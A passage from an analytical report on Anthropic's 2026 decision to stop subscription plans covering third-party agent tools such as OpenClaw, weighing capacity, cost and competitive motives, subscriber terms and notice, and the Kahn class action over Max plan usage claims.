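| Anthropic's own automated tools | Restricted too | Restricted too | Still on the plan |
| After new servers arrive | The rule loosens | The rule stays | The rule stays |
| Outside tools that pay by the token | Allowed, since the price reduces demand | Welcome | Allowed at a disadvantage, or refused |

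The server shortage and the cost of subsidizing subscribers are hard to separate as motives, because the shortage makes the subsidy more expensive. While servers are scarce, Anthropic can't use the ones running a subscriber's agent to serve API customers, who would pay far more. Megalaa and colleagues estimated in October that subscriptions lower Anthropic's average revenue per megawatt of computing by about $36 million.

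### The shortage in early 2026

Anthropic was short of capacity in March mostly during busy hours. From 13 to 28 March it doubled the five-hour usage limits outside those hours, including for people on the free plan. According to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026), the busy period ran from 8 am to 2 pm US Eastern time on weekdays. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 27 March that Anthropic had also cut what paying users could do during that period. Both changes make sense for a company with too few servers at midday and spare ones at night.

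Demand was also growing fast. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $30 billion in early May, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

The service was also unreliable, but this is weaker evidence of a lack of servers because outages can have other causes. On 31 March Anthropic (2026) listed 90-day uptime of 98.89% for the Claude website, 99.04% for the API and 99.27% for Claude Code, equivalent to about 24, 21 and 16 hours of downtime. An engineer on Anthropic's reliability team, replying to a Hacker News post by timpera (2026), *Claude loses its >99% uptime in Q1 2026*, blamed the outage of 26 and 27 March on a networking fault.

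The pattern of busy and quiet hours casts doubt on Cherny's explanation. An OpenClaw assistant that checks in every hour does so 168 times a week, and only 30 of those checks fall in the busy period. The other 82% come at times when Anthropic had just been giving away extra use. If the only problem was a midday shortage, Anthropic could have kept OpenClaw on the plan at night and at weekends, since it had already applied different limits at different hours in March.

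Anthropic may have had reasons not to limit the restriction to busy hours. It may need the quiet hours for training and research, and OpenClaw users probably give their assistants most of their real work during the day. A rule that varied by time of day would also have been harder to explain to people whose assistants run unattended. But Cherny's argument was about agents that run continuously, which have the largest share of their use outside busy hours.

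### What happened when new servers arrived

On 6 May Anthropic announced a deal to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Anthropic expected the deal to provide more than 300 megawatts of new capacity, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, within the month. On the same day it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on its paid plans, removed the busy-hour reduction for Pro and Max, and raised the API limits for its Opus models.

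Dario Amodei said on stage that Anthropic's compute deal with SpaceX was meant to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) linked the earlier caps and the shift to usage-based pricing to Anthropic's struggle to meet developers' needs.

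Anthropic raised limits as soon as it got more servers, which is the best public evidence that the shortage was real. If the shortage had only been an excuse, Anthropic would have had little reason to raise them.

But Anthropic did not restore coverage for outside tools. A week later, it announced that it would also move OpenClaw's Claude Code route off the plan limits, and according to the one clear report, it was still charging extra for the direct route in July. Verified Ultra subscribers, who no longer have a five-hour cap, can now use a week's allowance as fast as they like in Claude Code. It is hard to see why a capacity shortage at busy hours would still prevent them from using the same allowance through OpenClaw.

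None of the three changes in May raised the weekly allowance, so Anthropic may have had enough servers to handle busy periods but not enough for every subscriber to use more over a whole week. A capacity shortage is therefore a reasonable explanation for keeping the rule in May. It explains less well why the rule lasted into the summer and perhaps beyond, unless demand grew as fast as supply.

### What the securities filing adds

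In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors on 26 October that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. It also warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply much of this computing, need it for their own AI products and could prioritize their own needs. Anthropic lists changing usage limits among its risks, according to Rijo (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*.

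Companies write such warnings to protect themselves, so the warnings are weak evidence about one decision in April. The financial figures are more helpful. Parekh (2026) calculated in *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing, that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue in that quarter was almost 15 times that of a year earlier, while computing costs were four times as high. Customers were therefore arriving much faster than Anthropic was adding servers, although part of the gap may come from models that are cheaper to run.

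The figures also fit a company trying to control its costs. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, its first in the six quarters shown. Its operating loss for the first half was $693 million, so it must have lost about $1.7 billion in the first quarter. The new rule for outside tools took effect four days into the second quarter. It can't have caused much of the improvement, since subscriptions bring in only about a tenth of revenue and only some subscribers used OpenClaw. But it was a measure one would expect from Anthropic at the time. Axios reported in April that Anthropic was presenting itself to Wall Street as the more economical company, whereas a former employee of several AI labs said people at OpenAI assumed its chief executive, Sam Altman, could always raise more money.

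Anthropic's incentives have since changed. Forlini put the company's commitments for future computing at $542 billion to $567 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Parekh and Mowshowitz, 2026) gave about $800 billion, probably because it counted more of Anthropic's leases. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave whenever they like. Once Anthropic has to pay for a server anyway, leaving it idle earns nothing. As these contracts start, Anthropic should therefore have less reason to turn away use for lack of servers, and should worry more about losing subscribers.

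### Steinberger's move to OpenAI

On 14 February, 48 days before Cherny's post, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, announced that he was joining OpenAI. The Next Web reported that Altman wrote that Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents" and that OpenAI would keep supporting OpenClaw. From then on, Anthropic was subsidising the use of a project whose creator worked for its main rival.

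Steinberger's move can't have prompted the policy, because Anthropic had started blocking third-party tools in January. It could have affected the order of enforcement, since Anthropic chose OpenClaw as the first target in April. But OpenClaw was also the best-known third-party tool and probably one of the largest loads on the subscription plans, so Anthropic would have had good reason to start with it even if Steinberger had stayed independent.

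The January block shows only that Steinberger's new job was not the original reason for restricting third-party tools. Anthropic's defenders sometimes cite it as proof that competition played no part, but its best-known target was OpenCode, a direct competitor to Claude Code, so Anthropic had a competitive reason to act then as well.

### Anthropic's competing products

By April, Anthropic had its own versions of much of what OpenClaw does:

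- In January 2026 it released Claude Cowork as a research preview. Cowork can read files, operate other applications and carry out tasks with many steps.
- By early April, Claude Code could repeat a task on a schedule and take instructions through Telegram or Discord.
- In September it began merging Cowork with the main Claude app, so that users could go from a simple question to a long task in one conversation.

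Cowork mattered commercially. According to Rijo, Anthropic says in the filing that people took it up faster than Claude Code at the same stage. Cowork is probably not a copy of OpenClaw, because Anthropic must have been working on it before OpenClaw became famous in late January. Steinberger's complaint about copying fits the messaging features better.

What Anthropic chose to restrict also supports the critics. After 4 April, a subscriber could have Claude Code repeat a task all day on the plan, while a single short request through OpenClaw's direct route cost extra. Anthropic already measured every subscriber's use, so it could have restricted heavy use without knowing which program someone was using.

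Cherny's point about caching is the main reason to restrict subscriptions by program anyway. But usage limits already seem to count some of the waste from poor caching against users. When subscribers complained in March that their sessions were running out too quickly, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic suggested that failures to reuse stored text were a likely cause, PiunikaWeb reported.

Other facts are hard to explain if Anthropic simply wanted to get rid of OpenClaw:

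- OpenClaw users could still use every Claude model by paying for tokens, and Anthropic offered them discounts of up to 30%.
- Cherny contributed code that made OpenClaw cheaper to run on Claude.
- Cherny said that OpenClaw could go on using the plan through Claude Code, although Anthropic's filters often got in the way.
- The separate credit that Anthropic planned in May would also have covered its own `claude -p` command and GitHub Actions.

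The last of these is the most revealing, because it would have made some of Anthropic's own tools less attractive. Anthropic would have had a reason to do that if it was concerned about the cost of automated use, but not if it was concerned only with rivals.

The continued sale of tokens is weaker evidence, because Anthropic could profit from OpenClaw users at API prices and still want its own products to be the cheaper choice. The Next Web saw the April decision as part of a wider pattern, in which Anthropic is happy for other companies to build on Claude as long as it keeps the relationship with the customer. In March Anthropic had committed $100 million to a network of consulting partners, and it had also opened a marketplace where companies can buy other developers' Claude-based software. Anthropic takes no commission on those sales, but it controls the marketplace.

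### How other companies handled heavy use

OpenAI let people use its Codex subscription in OpenClaw, and OpenClaw still recommends this in its late-2026 documentation. OpenAI also used Anthropic's troubles to attract customers. It reset the Codex limits on all its plans on 27 March, just as Anthropic was tightening its own, and in May it offered new business customers two free months of Codex.

By early October OpenAI had halved the usage included in its $200 plan and removed the comparisons between plans from its pricing page, according to Megalaa and colleagues. The lower limit was close to the general cut that Anthropic's critics had recommended in April.

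OpenAI's example suggests that Anthropic didn't have to single out outside tools to limit its costs. But OpenAI may have had more spare servers in the spring, and it had its own reasons to welcome OpenClaw users because it employed the tool's creator. OpenAI's later cut also affected $200-plan subscribers who had never used an outside tool. A similar cut by Anthropic in April would have come only days after it reduced limits at busy hours, and would have angered many more subscribers than the OpenClaw rule did.

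GitHub took a different approach with Copilot, its coding assistant, by changing how it charged for its own product. In early June 2026 it replaced Copilot's fixed allowance of requests with billing based on tokens, despite objections from many developers, and customers lost a predictable allowance. Flat prices were therefore also under pressure at a company that wasn't in a dispute over OpenClaw, which makes it more believable that cost was a real concern for Anthropic.

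There is much less evidence about Google. OpenClaw's documentation suggests subscriptions from OpenAI and three Chinese providers (Qwen Cloud, MiniMax and Z.AI) as alternatives to a Claude plan, but not one from Google. Google might forbid such use, or OpenClaw's developers might not recommend it. The list does show that several companies were willing to let subscribers use OpenClaw, but most of them were trying to win customers from the market leaders and may have accepted costs that Anthropic would not.

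These cases suggest that Anthropic needed to respond to heavy use but could choose how. It could have lowered everyone's limits, as OpenAI later did on one plan, or charged everyone by the token, as GitHub did. Instead, it stopped subscriptions from covering third-party tools, which left people who used only Claude's own apps unaffected.

### Why Anthropic paused the May plan

Anthropic gave no reason for calling off the separate credit on 15 June. Press reports suggested several, and they are not equally convincing.

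Developers were angry. Axios reported that replies to Noah Zweben's post in May were full of criticism, with some people calling the changes "gaslighting" and saying they were moving to Codex. But most of this was visible within a day or so of the announcement, and Anthropic kept to its plan for another month. Anger could still be the main reason if cancellations rose as the date approached, but Anthropic has published no cancellation figures.

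Reports that OpenAI was considering steep cuts to its API prices fit the timing better. If OpenAI had lowered its prices just as the new credit began, $100 of Claude use at API prices would have looked much smaller next to what $100 could buy from OpenAI.

The planned share listing is a less convincing cause. On 1 June, two weeks before the pause, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its filing. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, thought the shares could begin trading as early as October. A company preparing to list would want to avoid a public fight with its customers, especially in a week when it faced a proposed class action over the Max plans' allowances. But investors care about margins too, and the May plan would have reduced an expensive subsidy. Anthropic must also have been preparing the draft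 when it announced the credit in May, so the listing alone doesn't explain why it changed its mind.

The new servers may also have helped Anthropic keep automated use on the plans. It expected to have the SpaceX capacity by early June, which would let it serve that use without turning away as many API customers. No announcement mentions this connection, but the timing is consistent with it.

Later events make competition with OpenAI a more plausible motive. Megalaa and colleagues wrote in October that OpenAI had gained goodwill by resetting its limits, and that this had repeatedly forced Anthropic to withdraw planned cuts to its subscriptions. They did not single out the June pause, but it looks like another example. By October, Anthropic also had more reason to fear OpenAI. Mowshowitz thought the company had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, when Anthropic's revenue growth slowed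 to 45%.

The pause also shows that competition can push Anthropic in two directions. Anthropic has a reason to restrict outside harnesses if it wants people to use Claude Code and Cowork, but a reason to allow them if it wants to keep subscribers from leaving for OpenAI. In June it relented on use that runs through Claude Code, but apparently not on the direct route. That would make sense if Anthropic wanted to keep its subscribers and keep them in its own software, but it would make equal sense if Anthropic trusted Claude Code to use the cache well.

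### Evidence that would separate the motives

The simplest account that fits most of these facts is that Anthropic looked for something to cut because of the shortage, and outside tools were the easiest choice because it had its own products. Cherny came close to saying this when he wrote that Anthropic was "prioritizing our customers using our products and API". Taking servers away from OpenClaw users would have helped with capacity, costs and competition, so people inside Anthropic could have supported the decision for different reasons.

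Records from before April could show which reason mattered most. They might show when Anthropic decided to charge for outside tools and whether it considered other options, such as covering them only at quiet hours or approving tools that used the cache well. Rejecting those options because they would have saved too little computing would support Cherny's explanation, while rejecting them because people would have stayed with OpenClaw instead of trying Cowork would support Steinberger's. Figures on outside tools' share of the load at busy hours in March would also help, since a tiny share would make the shortage a poor reason for the rule.

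Anthropic's later decisions could also help show its motive. If the rule exists because of a server shortage, Anthropic should loosen it as more servers arrive. If Anthropic keeps raising limits for its own apps but still excludes an outside tool that uses the cache as efficiently as Claude Code, neither a shortage nor inefficiency would be a good explanation. If it starts charging separately for its own scheduled and unattended agents too, cost would look like the stronger motive.

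## What had subscribers been promised?

Anthropic's written terms allowed it to stop covering OpenClaw, even without notice. But it had let subscribers use the tool for months, and in February it had told them nothing was changing. For tools that called Claude directly with a subscription login, the April decision mostly enforced an old rule. Subscribers who ran tools through Claude Code have a stronger case that Anthropic broke a promise.

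### The old rule on automated access

By June 2024, well over a year before OpenClaw existed, Anthropic's consumer terms prohibited using Claude "through automated or non-human means", except through its APIs. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect for US subscribers on 8 October 2025, kept the ban but changed the exceptions. People could automate their use with an API key or where Anthropic otherwise explicitly permitted it.

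A subscriber could have argued that the 2024 exception covered tools on the direct route, since they send their requests to Anthropic's API. The 2025 exception requires an API key, which this route doesn't use. Unless Anthropic had explicitly permitted OpenClaw, using it to check an inbox this way broke the terms.

The ban is very broad, though. Read literally, it would also cover Claude Code working through a list of tasks overnight, if Anthropic hadn't offered that feature itself. A lot therefore depends on what counts as explicit permission. The terms don't say what form it has to take, so it is unclear whether an employee's post on X would be enough.

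Other parts of the terms also favour Anthropic:

- It may change what a subscription includes, and it doesn't guarantee that any feature will stay available.
- It may withdraw access to all or part of its services at any time, and it accepts no liability for doing so.
- If it leaves a rule unenforced for a while, it can still enforce the rule later.
- Subscribers have to follow any guidelines it posts for its services, so it can add rules without rewriting the main terms.

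The third of these is Anthropic's answer to anyone who points out that it had tolerated OpenClaw.

Subscribers had some protection against price increases. Anthropic cannot raise a subscription fee during a period the subscriber has paid for, and it must give at least 30 days' notice of an increase. These rules probably didn't apply in April because the monthly fee stayed the same, although running the same assistant now cost more.

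Anthropic also has to let people accept any additional fee before it charges them. Most subscribers had that chance, because they had to switch on extra usage first. But some presumably had it on already, and any who missed the email could have started paying for OpenClaw use on Saturday without having agreed to that charge.

### What Anthropic told users in February

OpenClaw's users had little reason to think they were breaking a rule. On 22 January, the setup page for OpenClaw, then still called Clawdbot, let users connect Claude with either an API key or a plan login. The developers recommended the plan login for "using your Claude subscription" and did not mention Anthropic's terms. The setup used a command that Anthropic provided.

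OpenClaw's developers couldn't give permission on Anthropic's behalf. But Anthropic knew about the project from the trademark dispute that same month, and the logins kept working.

In February, Anthropic added a much clearer rule to its Claude Code documentation. Subscribers could not use a plan login "in any other product, tool, or service", including the Agent SDK. The newsletter AI Agents Gone Wild described the confusion that followed. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic first said that people could experiment freely but that commercial products should use API keys. He apologised 51 minutes later for what he called a "docs clean up", and wrote: "Nothing is changing about how you can use the Agent SDK and MAX subscriptions!" Rob Zolkos pointed out that the strict wording was still in the documentation.

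Anthropic then made a broader statement, which Engineer's Codex quotes: "Nothing changes around how customers have been using their account". The company said it would not cancel accounts and that the edit only made existing wording consistent.

In response, one Reddit user regretted spending two months building a tool around Claude. Tan treated the new text as a real ban and wrote that blocking people for using what they had paid for was "a business model failure". Engineer's Codex concluded that personal use of the Agent SDK was explicitly allowed, but the line between a personal experiment and a product was still unclear.

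A customer running OpenClaw on the direct route could reasonably have taken the broader statement to mean that they could continue, since this was how they had been using their account. But Anthropic was describing the effect of one edit and did not say how long the arrangement would last.

By November, Anthropic's legal page was much closer to what Shihipar had said. It now included the SDK, which the February text had ruled out, in the "ordinary, individual usage" that the advertised limits assume. It also had the exception for people who sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code. The rule for developers had barely changed. If Anthropic had published this version in February, subscribers would have had a much better idea of which route was likely to last.

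### A broken promise or an old rule?

Anthropic had a written rule on the direct route, and there is no clear record that it made an exception to it for OpenClaw. This supports the view that it was enforcing its terms in April.

But Anthropic didn't treat these subscribers as rule-breakers. It let them keep using the same plan login if they paid for the tokens, and Boris Cherny attributed the change to capacity and the design of the plans. So the decision looks more like a change in what the plan included. The terms also allow that, but a subscriber who had relied on the February statement would have good reason to feel misled.

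The complaint is stronger for use through Claude Code, because Shihipar had specifically said that nothing was changing for the Agent SDK. Anthropic's filters still blocked some of this use in April, although Cherny had said it was allowed. Even if the blocking was a mistake, subscribers couldn't rely on what Anthropic had told them.

The weight the February assurance deserves depends on how long subscribers could reasonably expect it to last. No one could expect it to bind Anthropic forever, but someone who renewed a plan in late March might fairly have expected it to last through the month they had just paid for.

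### Was the notice fair?

Anthropic says in its US terms that it will try to give reasonable notice if it stops offering a service, except in urgent situations such as abuse or problems with running the service. This may not strictly apply to the April decision, since OpenClaw was never Anthropic's service. Anthropic could also argue that a shortage of servers was urgent, but that is hard to reconcile with Peter Steinberger's account, in which Anthropic agreed to wait a week and didn't tell subscribers.

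Anthropic gave, or had committed to giving, much more notice of comparable changes:

| Change | Notice |
| --- | --- |
| OpenClaw loses plan coverage, April 2026 | Less than a day |
| Other third-party harnesses lose coverage | Some weeks, according to press reports |
| Separate credit for automated use, announced in May 2026 | 33 days |
| Increase in a subscription fee, under the US terms | At least 30 days |

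An older version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* for British subscribers also promised at least 30 days' notice, where feasible, of changes that materially reduced the service. Subscribers who then wanted to leave could get a partial refund. Anthropic has since replaced that version, so British subscribers may not have had these rights in April 2026. The promise shows, however, that Anthropic once considered a month's notice practical for this kind of change.

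Payments are normally non-refundable under the US terms, so Anthropic offered more than it had to with the credit and refund. But neither gave people more time to prepare, and some would have been asleep when the rule took effect. Roboin (2026) gave the start as 4 am, which was Sunday morning, Japan time.

Less than a day's notice was too short, even with the refund. The weekly limits would have capped the cost to Anthropic of a longer notice period, and Anthropic accepted a similar cost in May when it announced the separate credit a month in advance.

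### The advertised multiples

Anthropic's advertising was about how much subscribers could use Claude. According to the complaint in *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), the sales page read "Choose 5x or 20x more usage than Pro". That wording gives some support to critics who thought the allowance was theirs to use as they liked. But the complaint doesn't cite any promise that the allowance would work in other companies' programs, and the site directed visitors to Claude Code. The April decision didn't change the size of the allowance, but it reduced the number of places where subscribers could use it.

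Anthropic had also dealt with nonstop use before. It introduced weekly limits in July 2025 after some people had run Claude Code "continuously in the background, 24/7", according to Engadget's *Anthropic hit with lawsuit over its Claude Max usage limits*. It emailed subscribers to say how many hours of use most of them could expect each week. The complaint puts the figures for the three plans together:

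| Plan | Sonnet 4, hours a week | Multiple of Pro | Opus 4, hours a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pro | 40 to 80 | 1 | Not given |
| Max 5x | 140 to 280 | 3.5 | 15 to 35 |
| Max 20x | 240 to 480 | 6 | 24 to 40 |

A typical Max 20x subscriber couldn't have used up the weekly Sonnet allowance with a single session, even one that ran for all 168 hours of the week. Anthropic warned in its emails that people who run several copies of Claude Code at once would reach their limits sooner.

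By the summer of 2025, Anthropic knew that some subscribers ran agents day and night, and it had set limits with them in mind. This weakens Cherny's statement that the plans weren't built for the way third-party tools use Claude. However, those limits were for Claude Code, and one person could use up the Opus allowance in a working week.

### The class action over the Max plans

The table is also the basis of a lawsuit. Karl Kahn, a subscriber in Washington, DC, sued Anthropic in federal court in San Francisco on 14 June 2026. The case is about how much use the Max plans provide and does not challenge the OpenClaw decision. Kahn upgraded to Max 20x on 21 April, more than two weeks after that decision. He found that one full five-hour session could use 15% of his weekly allowance, which would give him fewer than seven full sessions a week.

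Kahn argues that "20x more usage" should mean 20 times as much over a month, or at least over a week. By his calculation, Max 20x gave only six to eight times as much as Pro, and Max 5x gave 3.5 times as much. Subscribers couldn't easily notice this because each received only the email for their own plan.

He also disputes the claim that Max 20x saves buyers 50%. It costs twice as much as Max 5x, so it would have to provide four times the use to halve the price of each hour. On Sonnet 4 it provided about 1.7 times the use, so each hour cost more.

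These figures date from July 2025. Later figures for Max 20x from SemiAnalysis and Anthropic are both higher, but they differ. The plaintiffs may need better evidence for the months after the emails.

Kahn wants to represent everyone in the United States who has bought a Max plan on Anthropic's website or desktop app since 9 April 2025. That group would include people who used their plan for OpenClaw, but only because they bought an allowance that was allegedly too small. A second subscriber, Solomon Smith, later joined the case in a consolidated complaint. That complaint is probably the 8 September filing described in Engadget's *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms*.

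Anthropic answered that the multiples apply to each five-hour session and pointed to a help page explaining this. In September it asked the judge to dismiss the case, as reported in Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*, and called the suit a "failed effort to accuse Anthropic of deception".

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse allowed part of the case to continue on 6 November. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion to Dismiss*, Tse called the advertising "plausibly misleading". People pay for the plans by the month, so they could reasonably think the multiples apply to a month's use. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*, sets out what happened to each claim:

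| Claim | Result on 6 November |
| --- | --- |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Continues |
| Breach of contract | Continues |
| State consumer law, Smith | Continues |
| State consumer law, Kahn | Dismissed, but Kahn may add detail |
| State laws on unfair business practices and false advertising | Dismissed |
| Unfairly tightening limits during a billing period | Rejected |

Kahn's consumer-law claim failed because he hadn't shown that he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes. Tse allowed the plaintiffs to amend the dismissed claims. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so Tse has not found that Anthropic misled anyone. The court has not yet approved a class.

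Of the claims in the ruling, the rejected one about tightening limits is the closest to the April complaint about OpenClaw, because Anthropic also ended OpenClaw's coverage partway through many people's billing periods. A court might treat a change of permitted tools differently from a change of limits, but the rejection is not encouraging for someone who wants to sue over OpenClaw.

Tse's view of the help page is more useful to subscribers. Tse held that Anthropic could not rely on the page at this stage because it was two links away from the main sales pages. The February rule on plan logins was also away from those pages, in documentation for Claude Code. However, people have to tick a box accepting the consumer terms when they create an account, and those terms contain the ban on automated access. An OpenClaw user would also need to point to a misleading statement about outside tools,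 and "20x more usage" doesn't mention them.
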